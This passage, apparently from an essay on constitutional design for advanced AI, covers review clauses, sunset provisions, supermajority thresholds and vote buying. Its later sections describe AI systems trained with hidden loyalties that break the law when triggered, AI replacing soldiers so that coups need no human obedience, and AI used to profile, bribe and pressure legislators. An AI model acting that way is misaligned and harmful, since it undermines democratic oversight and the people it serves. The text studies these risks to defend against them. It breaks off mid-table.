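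Asking more often would shorten the wait but create other problems. Tremmel himself thinks five years is too short an interval for reform commissions, because a country needs periods when its basic rules are not in dispute. Frequent votes also give an ambitious actor more attempts at controlling a convention. Suppose a well-funded group has a 5% chance of winning any one vote and then controlling the convention. Over 40 years, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% if the vote comes every 20 years and about 40% if it comes every four.

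A convention with an open agenda could also propose removing the protections in the top tier, and the actor would know years in advance when it would have that chance. Michigan's procedure ends with a vote on the draft, which is a real safeguard, but the draft needs only a majority of the votes cast. If changing the top tier requires 75 votes in two parliaments, a convention should not be able to change the same provisions more easily.

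Asking voters at long intervals is therefore most useful when incumbents control the amendment procedure and refuse every reform. A question that reaches the ballot without their consent gives voters a way around them. Ten or 20 years may be acceptable for that purpose, because entrenched incumbents become a problem more slowly than outdated definitions do.

### A trigger instead of a date

Drafters could tie the review to an event instead of a fixed interval. If a constitution had required a review as soon as an AI system scored 90% on Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, the review would have begun in September 2026. Michigan's voters will next be asked whether to rewrite their constitution in 2042.

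But the test score would be a bad trigger for a review. Epoch AI had revised the test that June, so a government that wanted to avoid the review could have argued in court about which version counted. The score also has little to do with whether a clause on, say, police surveillance still works.

A better trigger would be a measure of whether the clause still works. For the rule that an officer must approve each use of force, the measure could be the average time officers spend on a decision. If that fell below one minute, approval would probably have become a formality and a review would be due. However, the army would hold the figures, and a government that wanted approval to remain a formality could hide them or have officers wait 60 seconds before approving.

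Someone who wants a review can also provoke the event that triggers it. A government that wanted to loosen a limit on AI surveillance might exaggerate an attack to start a review while people were frightened. Madison thought danger had helped Americans write their state constitutions because it "repressed the passions most unfriendly to order and concord". But that danger came from outside, and trusting leaders is less likely to be safe when they benefit from the alarm.

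With a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide when a review is due. Portugal's parliament must usually wait five years between revisions, but four fifths of its members can start one at any time. For AI, a constitution could set a latest date for a review and let any one of several bodies bring it forward, such as a court, the independent inspectors or a third of parliament. That would make it harder for a government to block an early review. The review should begin with a commission limited to the clauses in question, which should stay in force meanwhile, so that a false alarm would waste some time and money but would not weaken protection.

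### AI tools for drafting and deliberation

AI could make conventions cheaper, which might make shorter intervals more practical. The legal scholars Albert and Frazier write that AI can now draft a constitution for any country, but they do not want it to replace popular consent. They divide constitution-making into steps that need different amounts of public participation, and argue that designers should use AI in some of them.

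An AI system would be well suited to comparing a draft clause with those of other countries, checking 200 articles for contradictions, translating a draft into every language spoken in the country, or sorting tens of thousands of public submissions by subject. Delegates could also use it to test a proposed definition against hundreds of hypothetical cases before voting on it. A small state with few constitutional lawyers would gain most from this help.

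Even if AI had drafted the text, Michigan would still have had to elect 148 delegates, who would then have had to agree with one another and persuade the voters. Those steps make up most of the burden of a convention. Chileans voted by 78% in 2020 to replace their constitution, then rejected one complete draft in 2022 and another in 2023. AI would be more useful if it helped delegates find compromises, but it cannot remove the fear that keeps voters from calling a convention. Easier drafting may even increase that fear, since every interest group could arrive with its own finished constitution and thousands of machine-written letters supporting it.

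The choice of supplier can then affect what the constitution says. Suppose all 148 delegates use one company's AI system to summarise evidence and suggest wording, and a clause requiring outside inspection of AI companies has 78 supporters and 70 opponents. If slightly slanted summaries change the minds of seven supporters, about 5% of the delegates, the clause fails by 71 to 77. Leaving out one good argument or always listing the drawbacks first might be enough to do this without any false statements, and the delegates would have no other version to compare.

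The company might not intend any of this, since a system can pick up a bias in training that its maker has not noticed. If everyone relies on that system, they all make the same mistake. The supplier could also see confidential drafts and learn where each delegate was willing to compromise. A government that supplied the system would have the same advantages over a body whose job is to limit its power. It might then use similar tools on voters at ratification, and experiments on AI persuasion are relevant to that risk.

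Delegates could protect themselves by using systems from several competing suppliers and running at least one on the convention's own computers, where no supplier could read the drafts. They could publish every summary alongside the submissions it was based on, and have people read a random sample to see what the systems had left out. Using competing suppliers helps less when they all want the same thing, as AI companies may when delegates discuss how strictly to regulate them. For clauses on that subject, the convention should pay human experts from outside the industry to prepare the evidence, even if that is slower.

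## Can a protection be written to expire or to be reviewed?

Jefferson wanted whole constitutions to expire, but drafters can also attach a date to a single provision. They have four main ways of doing this, which differ in what happens if nobody acts when the date arrives:

| Device | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The provision lapses | Canada: a law's exemption from certain rights ends after five years |
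| Review clause | The provision stays in force, but someone must reconsider it | Canada: political leaders had to discuss the amendment rule within 15 years |
| Temporary unamendability | The provision stays in force, but amendment becomes possible | United States: no amendment on the slave trade before 1808 |
| Waiting period | The whole constitution becomes open to revision again | Portugal: five years between ordinary revisions |

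Portugal's parliament can bypass the waiting period between constitutional revisions if four fifths of its members vote to start early. They did so in 1992 for the Maastricht Treaty, in 2001 for the International Criminal Court and in 2005 to allow a referendum on a European treaty. The wait therefore held back changes that only one side wanted, but not those with very broad support.

### The slave trade before 1808

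Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would affect two clauses. One stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people until that year, and the other required Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population. John Rutledge of South Carolina had refused to accept an amendment rule that would let other states interfere with slavery.

The limit on Congress's power over the slave trade ended in 1808, while the tax clause stayed in force but could be amended from then on. No amendment changed it until 1913, when the Sixteenth Amendment exempted income taxes from it.

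In March 1807, Congress passed a law banning the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed such a ban. But traders also knew that date in advance. South Carolina reopened its trade at the end of 1803, and ships brought about 40,000 captive Africans there before the ban took effect. Similarly, a government that knew a ban on AI surveillance would begin in four years could spend those years collecting data.

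In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. A later Congress could have repealed it early because it would have been an ordinary law, whereas Article V barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause protecting the slave trade.

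### Reviews that changed little

Section 49 of Canada's *Constitution Act, 1982* required the prime minister to hold a conference with the provincial premiers "within fifteen years" to review the amendment procedures, but it did not require them to vote on anything.

The deadline for satisfying section 49 was 17 April 1997. In June 1996 Prime Minister Jean Chrétien put the amendment rule on the agenda of a meeting that was mostly about the economy and social policy. Two earlier rounds of talks had covered parts of the rule, but Chrétien wrote in *Correspondence relating to the First Ministers' Meeting* (1996) that it was unclear whether they had fully satisfied section 49. Preston Manning, leader of the opposition Reform Party, asked in a debate published on openparliament.ca how half an hour could satisfy it if several days of earlier talks had not.

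The official record comes from CICS, the secretariat that organises these meetings. Its *First Ministers’ Conferences 1906–2004* describes the discussion as "of very short duration" and notes that the leaders did not decide how to continue it. Canada still has the same five amendment procedures.

Brazil gave its reviewers much more power. The *Temporary Constitutional Provisions Act*, part of the 1988 constitution, required a revision after five years and let an absolute majority of Congress, sitting as one chamber, approve changes. An ordinary amendment needs a three-fifths vote in each house, in two rounds of voting.

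Brazil's review opened in October 1993 with 17,000 proposed amendments. Left-wing parties wanted to keep the state companies and welfare benefits that right-wing parties hoped to cut. Each change needed yes votes from 293 of the 584 members, so opponents could block it by staying away. Corruption investigations and the coming election also distracted members. After nearly seven months they had passed four amendments, mostly on minor matters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Constitutional Reform Flickers Out in Brazil* (1994). The review eventually produced six amendments.

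The Federal Senate's *Constitution of the Federative Republic of Brazil* (2013) lists 72 amendments adopted by 2013 through the harder ordinary procedure. In 1995, under a new president with a large coalition, Congress used that procedure to loosen the state monopolies on oil and telecommunications, which had divided members during the review. The five-year review date had come before there was a majority for reform.

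The same transitional act required a popular vote on whether Brazil should be a republic or a monarchy, and whether it should have a presidential or parliamentary system. Voters chose a presidential republic in April 1993. This review produced a clear decision because it put specific questions to people who had to answer them on a set day. A review clause on AI could likewise require parliament to hold a recorded vote on a text written by an independent body.

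### Canada's five-year override

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets a legislature declare that a law applies despite certain rights, including free expression and equality. The declaration lapses after five years at most, but the legislature can renew it any number of times. According to *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (Brosseau and Dodsworth, 2024), Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to let the override cover fundamental freedoms only if it had the time limit.

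The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg expected the limit to force legislators to reconsider each override, often after a change of government. Section 33 cannot override the right to vote or the rule that a legislature normally sits for no more than five years. Voters therefore usually get an election before an override comes up for renewal.

The results of Quebec's three best-known overrides are mixed:

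| Override | At the five-year limit |
|---|---|
| 1982: all provincial laws | Lapsed, after a different party had taken office |
| 1988: French-only outdoor commercial signs | The same party allowed other languages, if French was predominant, and dropped the override |
| 2019: no religious symbols for many public employees | The same party renewed it in 2024 |

Only the first case fits Hogg's expectation about a change of government. In the second, pressure came from both the deadline and the UN Human Rights Committee, which had found in 1993 that the sign law violated free expression. Quebec has also renewed overrides in several public pension laws with very little debate. In 2001, the legal scholar Tsvi Kahana called such uses the "ignored practice" of section 33.

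On 27 November 2026, in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), six of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges upheld Quebec's section 33 override for its law on religious symbols. The majority held that a legislature can use section 33 without an earlier court ruling against the law or a pressing reason. But the judges unanimously rejected the law's ban on face coverings for members of the provincial legislature, because it infringed democratic rights that section 33 cannot override.

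The court also decided, by four votes to three, that judges may declare that a law violates the Charter even while an override keeps it in force. *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (CBA National, 2026) reports that the court made no such declaration in this case. In *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026), lawyers say the ruling could encourage more challenges. A declaration issued shortly before a renewal vote would make it harder for legislators to treat the vote as routine, although they could still ignore the declaration.

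### Did the USA PATRIOT Act's expiry dates work?

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act gave investigators wider surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. It is a useful test of expiry dates because Congress had to renew parts of it repeatedly.

In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent. It added some safeguards and set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect between devices and orders for business records. It extended these two powers again in 2010 and 2011 with no major changes. Over the first ten years, Congress mostly responded to the sunset clauses by renewing the powers or making them permanent.

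In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using the business records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Act did not authorise this. The power was due to expire on 1 June, and the Senate rejected a two-month extension. The remaining powers lapsed for a day before Congress restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection.

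The expiry date mattered in 2015 because supporters of bulk collection needed a vote to keep it. But the power had come up for renewal several times before the leak without bulk collection ending, because most of the public and many legislators did not know how the government used the power. An agency with a temporary AI surveillance power should therefore have to publish, well before each renewal vote, how often it uses the power, on how many people and with how many errors.

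The powers lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them. Investigators could still use them in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

### Interim constitutions

A whole constitution can be temporary too. South Africa's interim constitution took effect in April 1994, on the first day of the country's first election open to all races. It gave a Constitutional Assembly, made up of the 490 members of both houses of parliament, two years to adopt a permanent text by a two-thirds majority. The new text had to follow 34 principles that nobody could amend.

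The African National Congress held 312 seats, 15 short of two thirds, so it needed votes from other parties. If the Assembly had failed to reach two thirds, voters could have approved a text with 60% of the vote in a referendum. If the referendum had also failed, a new election would have followed. The interim constitution would have stayed in force throughout, so a blocking minority could not have left the country without a constitution.

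The Assembly adopted a text on 8 May 1996, one day before the deadline. In September the Constitutional Court refused to certify it, partly because the text did not entrench the Bill of Rights strongly enough. The Assembly corrected this, the court approved the new version in December, and the permanent constitution took effect in February 1997.

South Africa's interim constitution was written to serve until a permanent one replaced it. The legal scholar Ozan Varol also defends constitutions that end on a set date without a planned successor. Albert (2013), in *New Scholarship Review*, quotes his definition of a temporary constitution as one that "limits its own term and lapses at its expiration date unless re-enacted".

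Varol argues that temporary constitutions suit drafters who face great uncertainty. A mistake does less harm if it expires automatically, and later drafters can learn from how the text worked. Rival groups may also agree more easily if the losers know they will get another chance, and a party that dominates the founding cannot make its preferences permanent.

Madison objected that expiry makes property insecure and stirs up new factions, and both objections apply here too. A temporary text can also become permanent because nobody replaces it. West Germany adopted the Basic Law as a provisional text to last until reunification, but the reunified country kept it in 1990 and still uses it.

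The chance to revisit a protection later can also be dangerous. A group that expects its lead in AI to grow would accept strict limits for four years if it thought it would be strong enough by then to refuse a renewal. Its opponents would do better to insist on lasting limits while they still have the votes.

### Who wins if a provision lapses?

The effect of an expiry date depends on whether the provision restrains the government or empowers it. Imagine a parliament of 100 members in which 67 must agree to renew, amend or repeal a constitutional provision, so 34 can block any of these. One provision bans the police from using AI to identify people at demonstrations, and another lets an intelligence agency use AI to search everyone's messages.

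| Provision | With no expiry date | If it lapses after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on identifying demonstrators | 34 supporters of the ban can keep it | 34 allies of the police can end it |
| Power to search messages | 34 allies of the agency can keep it | 34 opponents of surveillance can end it |

If 60 members support the ban and 40 oppose it, an expiry date ends the ban against the wishes of most members. The 40 opponents don't have to propose a repeal or defend one in public. They could also demand something in return for renewing the ban, such as weaker rules on police data.

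With the same numbers, the surveillance power also lapses even though most members want to keep it. That could be a loss if the searches had prevented attacks. But to keep the power, the agency would have to persuade at least seven sceptical members, probably by accepting tighter limits on it.

Repeated renewals increase these effects. If each vote has an 80% chance of reaching 67, independently of the others, a provision has only a 33% chance of surviving five votes over 20 years. That risk may be acceptable for a surveillance power in exchange for regular scrutiny, but a ban meant to protect people permanently would probably lapse within those 20 years.

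An expiry date restrains a government only if renewal needs votes that the government does not control. If 51 votes were enough, a government with 55 seats could renew its own surveillance power every four years, much as Quebec's governing party renewed its override in 2024. It could also choose to let the ban lapse.

In this example, the surveillance power should lapse unless two thirds vote to renew it, while the ban should stay in force and face a compulsory vote after four years. If drafters worry that the ban may prove mistaken, they can borrow from the 1808 clause and make the ban easier to amend after a set date. They might require 67 votes to amend it during the first four years and 60 after that. The ban would remain in force if parliament did nothing, but blocking a correction would take more votes than before.

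Some provisions both grant a power and limit it. The earlier clause on autonomous weapons, for example, permits their use if an officer approves. If the whole clause lapsed, the army might argue that it no longer needed approval, while its critics might argue that it could no longer use the weapons. The text should therefore state that the limit remains in force after the permission expires.

If a surveillance power expired after four years, the agency that used it would still have a large archive of private messages, and perhaps AI models trained on them that could predict who was likely to join a protest. A sunset clause on such a power should require the agency to delete both and let independent inspectors examine its computers to confirm the deletion.

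## Can supermajority thresholds hold against an actor with a decisive AI advantage?

Renewal deadlines, tiers and ordinary amendment rules all depend on counting votes. A threshold restrains a powerful actor only if members of the voting body make up their own minds, the actor cannot change who those members are, and officials and soldiers obey the result.

A decisive AI advantage is a lead so large that rivals and institutions cannot effectively resist whoever holds it. By that definition, no voting rule can hold against one. But a supermajority threshold can obstruct an actor that is still building its lead, because that actor still needs votes, seats and people who follow orders.

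### Forty votes short

Suppose a faction holds 160 of the 300 seats in a parliament and wants to give the president sole control of the army's AI systems. The other 140 members oppose the plan.

| Threshold | Votes needed | Extra votes the faction needs | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 151 | None | 150 |
| Two thirds | 200 | 40 | 101 |
| Three quarters | 225 | 65 | 76 |
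| Four fifths | 240 | 80 | 61 |

Under a two-thirds rule, the opposition can lose 39 members and still block the amendment. How safe that margin is depends on whether members give way one at a time or all together.

Suppose a faction seeking an amendment pressures about 140 opponents, each with a 20% chance of giving in. If their responses are independent, about 28 will give in on average. The chance that at least 40 do is about 1%, and the chance that at least 65 do is practically zero. But if the pressure has a 20% chance of working on all of them and otherwise works on none, the faction has a 20% chance of success whether it needs 40 of their votes or 80, so raising the threshold doesn't reduce its chances.

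Legislators never vote completely independently. A party leader can deliver dozens of votes in one deal, so the faction may have to win over one person rather than 40. An AI advantage could make votes depend on each other in new ways. If the faction could read every opposition member's messages, for example, it would know about each attempt to organise against it.

### Buying votes against a rival

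*Buying Supermajorities* (1996), by Tim Groseclose and James Snyder, models what it costs to buy votes in a legislature. One buyer wants to change the law and makes offers first. A rival who wants to keep the law sees those offers and can then buy back just enough members to block the change. The payments can stand for anything members value, such as jobs, campaign help or silence about a secret.

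In the simplest version, members don't care about the bill itself. Suppose the faction's 160 members are loyal, the other 140 will sell their votes, and the defender of the existing text would spend up to 100 to save it. If the faction buys only the 40 votes it needs, the defender has to win back just one, so the faction must pay each of the 40 members 100, or 4,000 in total. Buying all 140 votes is much cheaper, because the defender then has to win back 101, and the faction can deter that by paying each of them just under 1, or about 139 in total.

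The same calculation gives a price of 184 under a three-quarters rule and 230 under a four-fifths rule. A higher threshold raises the price because the defender can block with fewer members, so each of them has to cost more.

All three prices are multiples of what the defender can spend, so they fall to 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3 if the defender has only 1 instead of 100. A faction with ten times the defender's resources could afford the purchase at any threshold up to 287 of the 300 votes. In this model, a threshold multiplies the resistance the defender can offer, so it helps a great deal against a slightly stronger actor but very little against one whose rivals cannot compete.

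### Offers that pay only for decisive votes

A vote buyer with no rival may need to spend almost nothing. *Bribing Voters* (Ernesto Dal Bó, 2007) shows that the buyer can do this by promising each member a large payment if her vote is decisive and a token payment otherwise.

Suppose an opposition member would lose 10 if the amendment passed. The faction promises her 11 if her yes vote decides the outcome and 1 if it makes no difference.

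| How the others vote | If she votes yes | If she votes no |
|---|---|---|
| The amendment passes without her | −10 + 1 = −9 | −10 |
| The amendment fails even with her | 1 | 0 |
| Her vote decides | −10 + 11 = 1 | 0 |

Voting yes is better for her in every row. If the faction makes the same offer to 41 members and they all accept, the amendment gets 201 votes, one more than it needs. No single vote is then decisive, so the faction pays only 41 tokens for a change that costs those members 410.

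A three-quarters rule raises the number of offers needed from 41 to 66, but the token payments can be tiny, so the total paid hardly changes. Only unanimity defeats the scheme, because every yes vote is then decisive and the faction owes 11 to each of the 140 members. Unanimity would also let a single member block any correction to the constitution.

The vote-buying scheme works only if members believe the buyer will pay, the buyer can see how each member voted, and the members can't agree among themselves to refuse. A secret ballot would stop the buyer from checking, but it would also stop voters from finding out how their representatives voted on the constitution.

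Members may also care how they vote, whatever the outcome. If each would need 5 to make up for the shame or lost support of voting yes, the token payment has to rise to about 6. The faction then pays 246 under the two-thirds rule and 396 under the three-quarters rule. A higher threshold therefore raises the price when members could lose something by accepting, such as their seats, their party's backing or, if a court convicts them, their freedom.

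Peru is the best-documented real case. President Alberto Fujimori's party won 52 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, nine short of a majority. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed opposition members to switch sides and filmed many of his meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido 2004), a study of Montesinos's records, found that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as he paid a politician. Exposure was evidently a bigger threat to him than the vote count. In September 2000 a cable channel broadcast a video of him paying a congressman, and Fujimori's government fell within weeks.

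### What could AI make cheaper?

Much of the work of winning 40 votes is finding out which 40 members to approach. Lobbyists learn this by getting to know members over many years. An AI system could go through every speech, vote, court record and financial filing of all 140 opponents in an afternoon, rank them by how likely they are to give in, and draft a different offer for each, such as a hospital for one member's district or a job for another's brother.

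Pressure could also become easier to apply. An actor far ahead in hacking could search members' phones for secrets or plant false ones. It could watch for signs that a bribed member was wavering, and make conditional offers like Dal Bó's by updating its forecast of the vote count as members talked to one another.

These are projections from what AI systems can already do with documents and computer networks. Montesinos used cash and videotape, without AI. The same tools would also help the faction's opponents, since journalists could trace payments faster and members could compare offers. The outcome depends on the gap between the two sides. If both have similar systems, the faction finds its 40 targets sooner, but its opponents also find the bribes sooner. If only the faction has them, votes become cheaper to buy and the faction is less likely to get caught.

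AI would make less difference to members who oppose the amendment on principle and whose voters agree with them. Ratification by voters raises separate questions about persuasion.

### Changing who sits in the chamber

An actor that cannot win over enough existing members of a legislature may be able to change its membership. South Africa's 1909 constitution let qualified Coloured men in the Cape vote on the same roll as white citizens. "Coloured" was a legal category that mainly covered people of mixed ancestry. Parliament could remove these voters from the roll only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. The National Party government tried to remove them with ordinary majorities in 1951, but the highest court struck down the law the next year. The government then held joint sittings in 1953 and 1954 and fell short of two thirds.

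In 1955 South Africa's government used an ordinary majority to enlarge the Senate from 48 members to 89, under new selection rules that gave the National Party 77 of them. Together with its 94 of the 159 seats in the lower house, this gave the party 171 of 248 votes, five more than the two-thirds majority it needed. In 1956 Parliament took Coloured voters off the common roll. The government had meanwhile enlarged the Appellate Division to 11 judges for constitutional cases, and ten of them upheld the new Senate.

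The threshold protected the right to vote, but a simple majority could still change the Senate's size. Germany had a similar gap until 2024, because a simple majority in the Bundestag could change the statute governing the Federal Constitutional Court (Abebe, Bisarya and colleagues, 2025, *Annual Review of Constitution-Building*). That year, the main parties wrote the court's basic structure into the constitution while they still had the votes.

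### Two thirds of the seats in Hungary

An electoral system can produce a supermajority without anyone packing a chamber. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 52.73% of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament, five more than it needed for two thirds (D&T's *Fidesz secures two-thirds victory* (2010)). A single vote by two thirds of parliament could amend the constitution, so Fidesz could make all its changes "in a formally legal manner", as the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2016) put it. Parliament passed the 2011 constitution by 262 votes to 44, with the Socialists and a green party boycotting the vote (D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011)).

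Fidesz then changed how parliament is elected. Election observers from the OSCE, a European security organisation, describe how the new law cut the number of seats to 199, redrew the constituencies and gave winning parties extra credit for their surplus votes. The results since then show how little the two-thirds rule has required:

| Election | Winner | Share of vote | Seats | Needed for two thirds |
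|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 263 of 386 | 258 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44% | 133 of 199 | 133 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 133 of 199 | 133 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 135 of 199 | 133 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 141 of 199 | 133 |

The Christian Science Monitor's *Hungary's leader claims mandate, dismissing EU concerns* attributes the 2014 supermajority to the new electoral system. In each of five consecutive elections, a single party has now won at least two thirds of the seats.

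The threshold did stop Fidesz once. The party lost two seats in by-elections in 2015, and in November 2016 Orbán's amendment against the resettlement of migrants got 131 votes, two short. It passed in a revised form in 2018, after Fidesz had regained its two-thirds majority.

The election of 12 April 2026 gave Orbán's opponents the same power. Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won 141 seats with 53.18% of the list vote, and Fidesz kept 52 (Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026*). In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Sadurski (2026) calls the result a mirror image of 2022 and sees Magyar turning Fidesz's own weapons against it.

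Tisza has used its majority quickly. In June it moved to limit prime ministers to eight years in office, counting the years Orbán had already served (Bayer, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*, 2026). On 13 July, with Fidesz boycotting the vote, parliament voted 139 to 6 for a procedure to remove the president if he refuses to sign a constitutional amendment. The amendment creating this procedure also includes a 12-year limit for members of parliament and a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges (New Vision, *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal*, 2026). Magyar argued that the president, whom Orbán's majority had elected, had failed to resist antidemocratic laws, and Fidesz replied that the change undermines the rule of law (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026).

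The two-thirds rule checked neither Orbán nor Tisza, however much better Tisza's aims may be. The new government seems to accept part of this criticism. Tüske (2026) reports in *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat* that it plans a more proportional electoral law, which would make two-thirds majorities less likely. If the three parties in parliament had shared the seats in proportion to their list votes in April, Tisza would have about 109, 24 fewer than it needs to amend the constitution alone.

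Magyar also wants a new constitution. Under a bill his government published on 4 December, a 40-member body would help prepare it, and the governing party would nominate only ten of the members. *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026) adds that the government expects the work to take a year and plans a referendum. But the body would have no power to decide anything, and the government would write the final text, according to *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026).

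### A stricter fraction in El Salvador

El Salvador's ruling party made the constitution easier to amend, even though it raised the required majority. Under the old rule, one Legislative Assembly approved an amendment and the next one, after an election, had to ratify it by two thirds. In January 2025, 57 of the 60 deputies ratified a change that lets a single assembly approve and ratify an amendment with three quarters of the votes, or 45. Nuevas Ideas, President Nayib Bukele's party, held 54 seats.

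The party already held three quarters of the seats, so raising the threshold from two thirds did not constrain it, and the change let it amend the constitution without first winning another election. On 31 July 2025 the assembly used the new procedure to abolish limits on presidential re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and end run-off elections. Deputies approved and ratified the amendments that same day, by 57 votes to 3. Under the old rule, ratification would have had to wait for the assembly due to be elected in 2027.

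Here too, the electoral rules enlarged the majority. Before the 2024 election, the assembly cut its membership from 84 to 60 and adopted a seat formula that favours large parties. Nuevas Ideas won about 71% of the vote, which would have given it 42 or 43 seats under a proportional allocation.

None of these governments needed an AI advantage. A constitution is already vulnerable if it lets a temporary majority set the size of the chamber, the electoral system or the sequence of votes. An actor with better AI might reach that majority sooner, for instance by testing millions of constituency maps to find the one that wins it the most seats.

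### If nobody has to obey

Losing a vote restrains the actor only if other people act on the result. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops and tanks into Moscow. They controlled the chain of command, but they still needed several hundred men to carry out the order to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

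AI could end an actor's dependence on soldiers and officials by replacing them. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes two further dangers. A developer could train hidden loyalties into systems that later spread through the army and the civil service, and these systems would appear to follow the law until those loyalties required them to break it. A few people in a company or government could also have sole access to the most capable systems, which would give them the equivalent of a vast staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers who answer to nobody else.

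Suppose a takeover needs 50 separate units to obey, and each has a 95% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is about 8%. If five AI-run systems replaced the 50 units, and each had the same 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey would be about 77%. With a single system, it would be 95%. Real units influence one another, and a coup can survive some refusals, but replacing many people with a few systems still removes many chances for someone to refuse.

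In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from AI systems escaping human control. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labour. A small lead at the start could become very large before the losing side had time to respond.

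Both works describe a future that may not arrive in this form. Robots have to be manufactured, armies buy equipment slowly, and a ruler with perfectly obedient software would still depend for some time on the people who run power stations and repair machines. Other governments with their own advanced AI might intervene. AI could also strengthen obedience to the constitution if developers built military systems to reject unlawful orders from anyone, including the president. Davidson and his colleagues recommend this, along with audits for hidden loyalties. It would make a failed amendment vote more binding than it is today, when a frightened soldier may follow an illegal order, but only if outsiders can verify how the systems work.

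### Blocking as a form of capture

An actor that benefits from the existing text only needs to block amendments. Suppose it controls 60 seats in the chamber of 300. To block an amendment, it needs 41 more members under a two-thirds rule, 16 more under three quarters, and one more under four fifths.

Each member may also be easier to persuade when the aim is to block an amendment rather than pass one. Where the threshold is a share of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against, so someone who would be ashamed to vote openly for one company's interests might agree to miss the vote and claim to be ill.

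Suppose a single company comes to supply all the army's AI systems, under a constitution whose drafters did not foresee such a supplier. Reformers propose an amendment requiring at least two independent suppliers, but it gets 190 votes, ten short of two thirds. The company keeps its position without breaking any rule or repealing any protection. The amendment rule makes it as hard to fill a gap in the constitution as to change an existing clause, and the company's lead may grow each year the gap remains.

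Hungary's constitution requires two thirds of parliament to change certain statutes, a rule originally meant to force compromise on subjects such as elections and the courts. Fidesz renamed these statutes "cardinal laws" and extended the requirement to pensions and some tax rules, according to Verfassungsblog. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti) describes how Fidesz also placed loyalists in long-term posts with a veto over what later governments could do. The OSCE's observers warned that a two-thirds rule would make the new constituency boundaries hard to redraw.

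These arrangements would have constrained a successor with an ordinary majority. With its proportional share of 109 seats, Tisza could have governed but could not have changed any of them, because Fidesz's share of about 79 would have been 12 more than it needed to block changes. The distorted electoral system that had let Fidesz entrench its policies also let Tisza remove them. Molnár (2026) reports in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* that Tisza plans to cut the number of cardinal laws, including those on farmland, the central bank and the state audit office. Abebe and colleagues point to Poland, where a new government has found some of its predecessor's changes difficult or impossible to reverse lawfully.

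Blocking reform can do harm even when no one plans to seize power. Before 2010, Hungarian law capped each candidate's campaign spending at 1 million forints (about €3,760), which almost everyone considered unrealistic. OSCE's *Parliamentary Elections, 11 April 2010* records that attempts to reform campaign finance failed after 2006 because the parties could not agree on the details and so could not reach the required two-thirds majority. Amendments in Fiji, Guyana and Jamaica have faced the same difficulty, according to Abebe and colleagues.

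### Delay, publicity and a line to defend

The best argument for keeping thresholds is that they force an aggressor to act slowly and in the open. South Africa's two-thirds rule delayed the removal of Coloured voters from the common voters' roll by about five years. It also forced the government to enlarge the Senate and the court publicly, which made its purpose hard to disguise. In 1955 a group of white women, who became known as the Black Sash, began standing outside public buildings in black sashes to mourn the constitution. The group opposed apartheid for the next four decades. It did not save the Coloured vote, so the case is better evidence that publicity builds resistance than that it brings a quick victory.

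Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) explains why a clear rule might matter even to a ruler who could ignore it. In his model, a ruler can abuse one group of citizens if another stands by, but loses power if both resist. A group that resists alone fails and suffers for it, so each group acts only if it expects the other to. A constitution helps them coordinate by defining in advance which acts both will treat as an abuse. People of any party can check that an amendment needed 200 votes and got 171, whereas they could argue for months about whether a reform was undemocratic in spirit.

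A focal point for resistance deters an actor only while joint resistance would succeed. An actor with a decisive AI advantage could defeat both groups together, so they would gain nothing by agreeing on when to resist, and the actor would have no reason to fear such an agreement.

Delay is also a weaker safeguard when technology moves fast. If a century of progress took ten years, a six-month wait between two votes would allow as much technological change as five years do now. The opposition could use that time to organise, but an actor whose lead was growing would be stronger by the end. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many institutions work to rigid schedules that could fall behind as everything else speeds up. A waiting period hurts an actor that must win a vote before its majority disappears, as in the German parliament's last week in March 2025, but helps one that only needs its rivals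 to do nothing.

### How large a lead can a threshold withstand?

The three assumptions behind a threshold fail at different points as an actor's lead grows:

| The actor's lead | Independent votes | Fixed voting body | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
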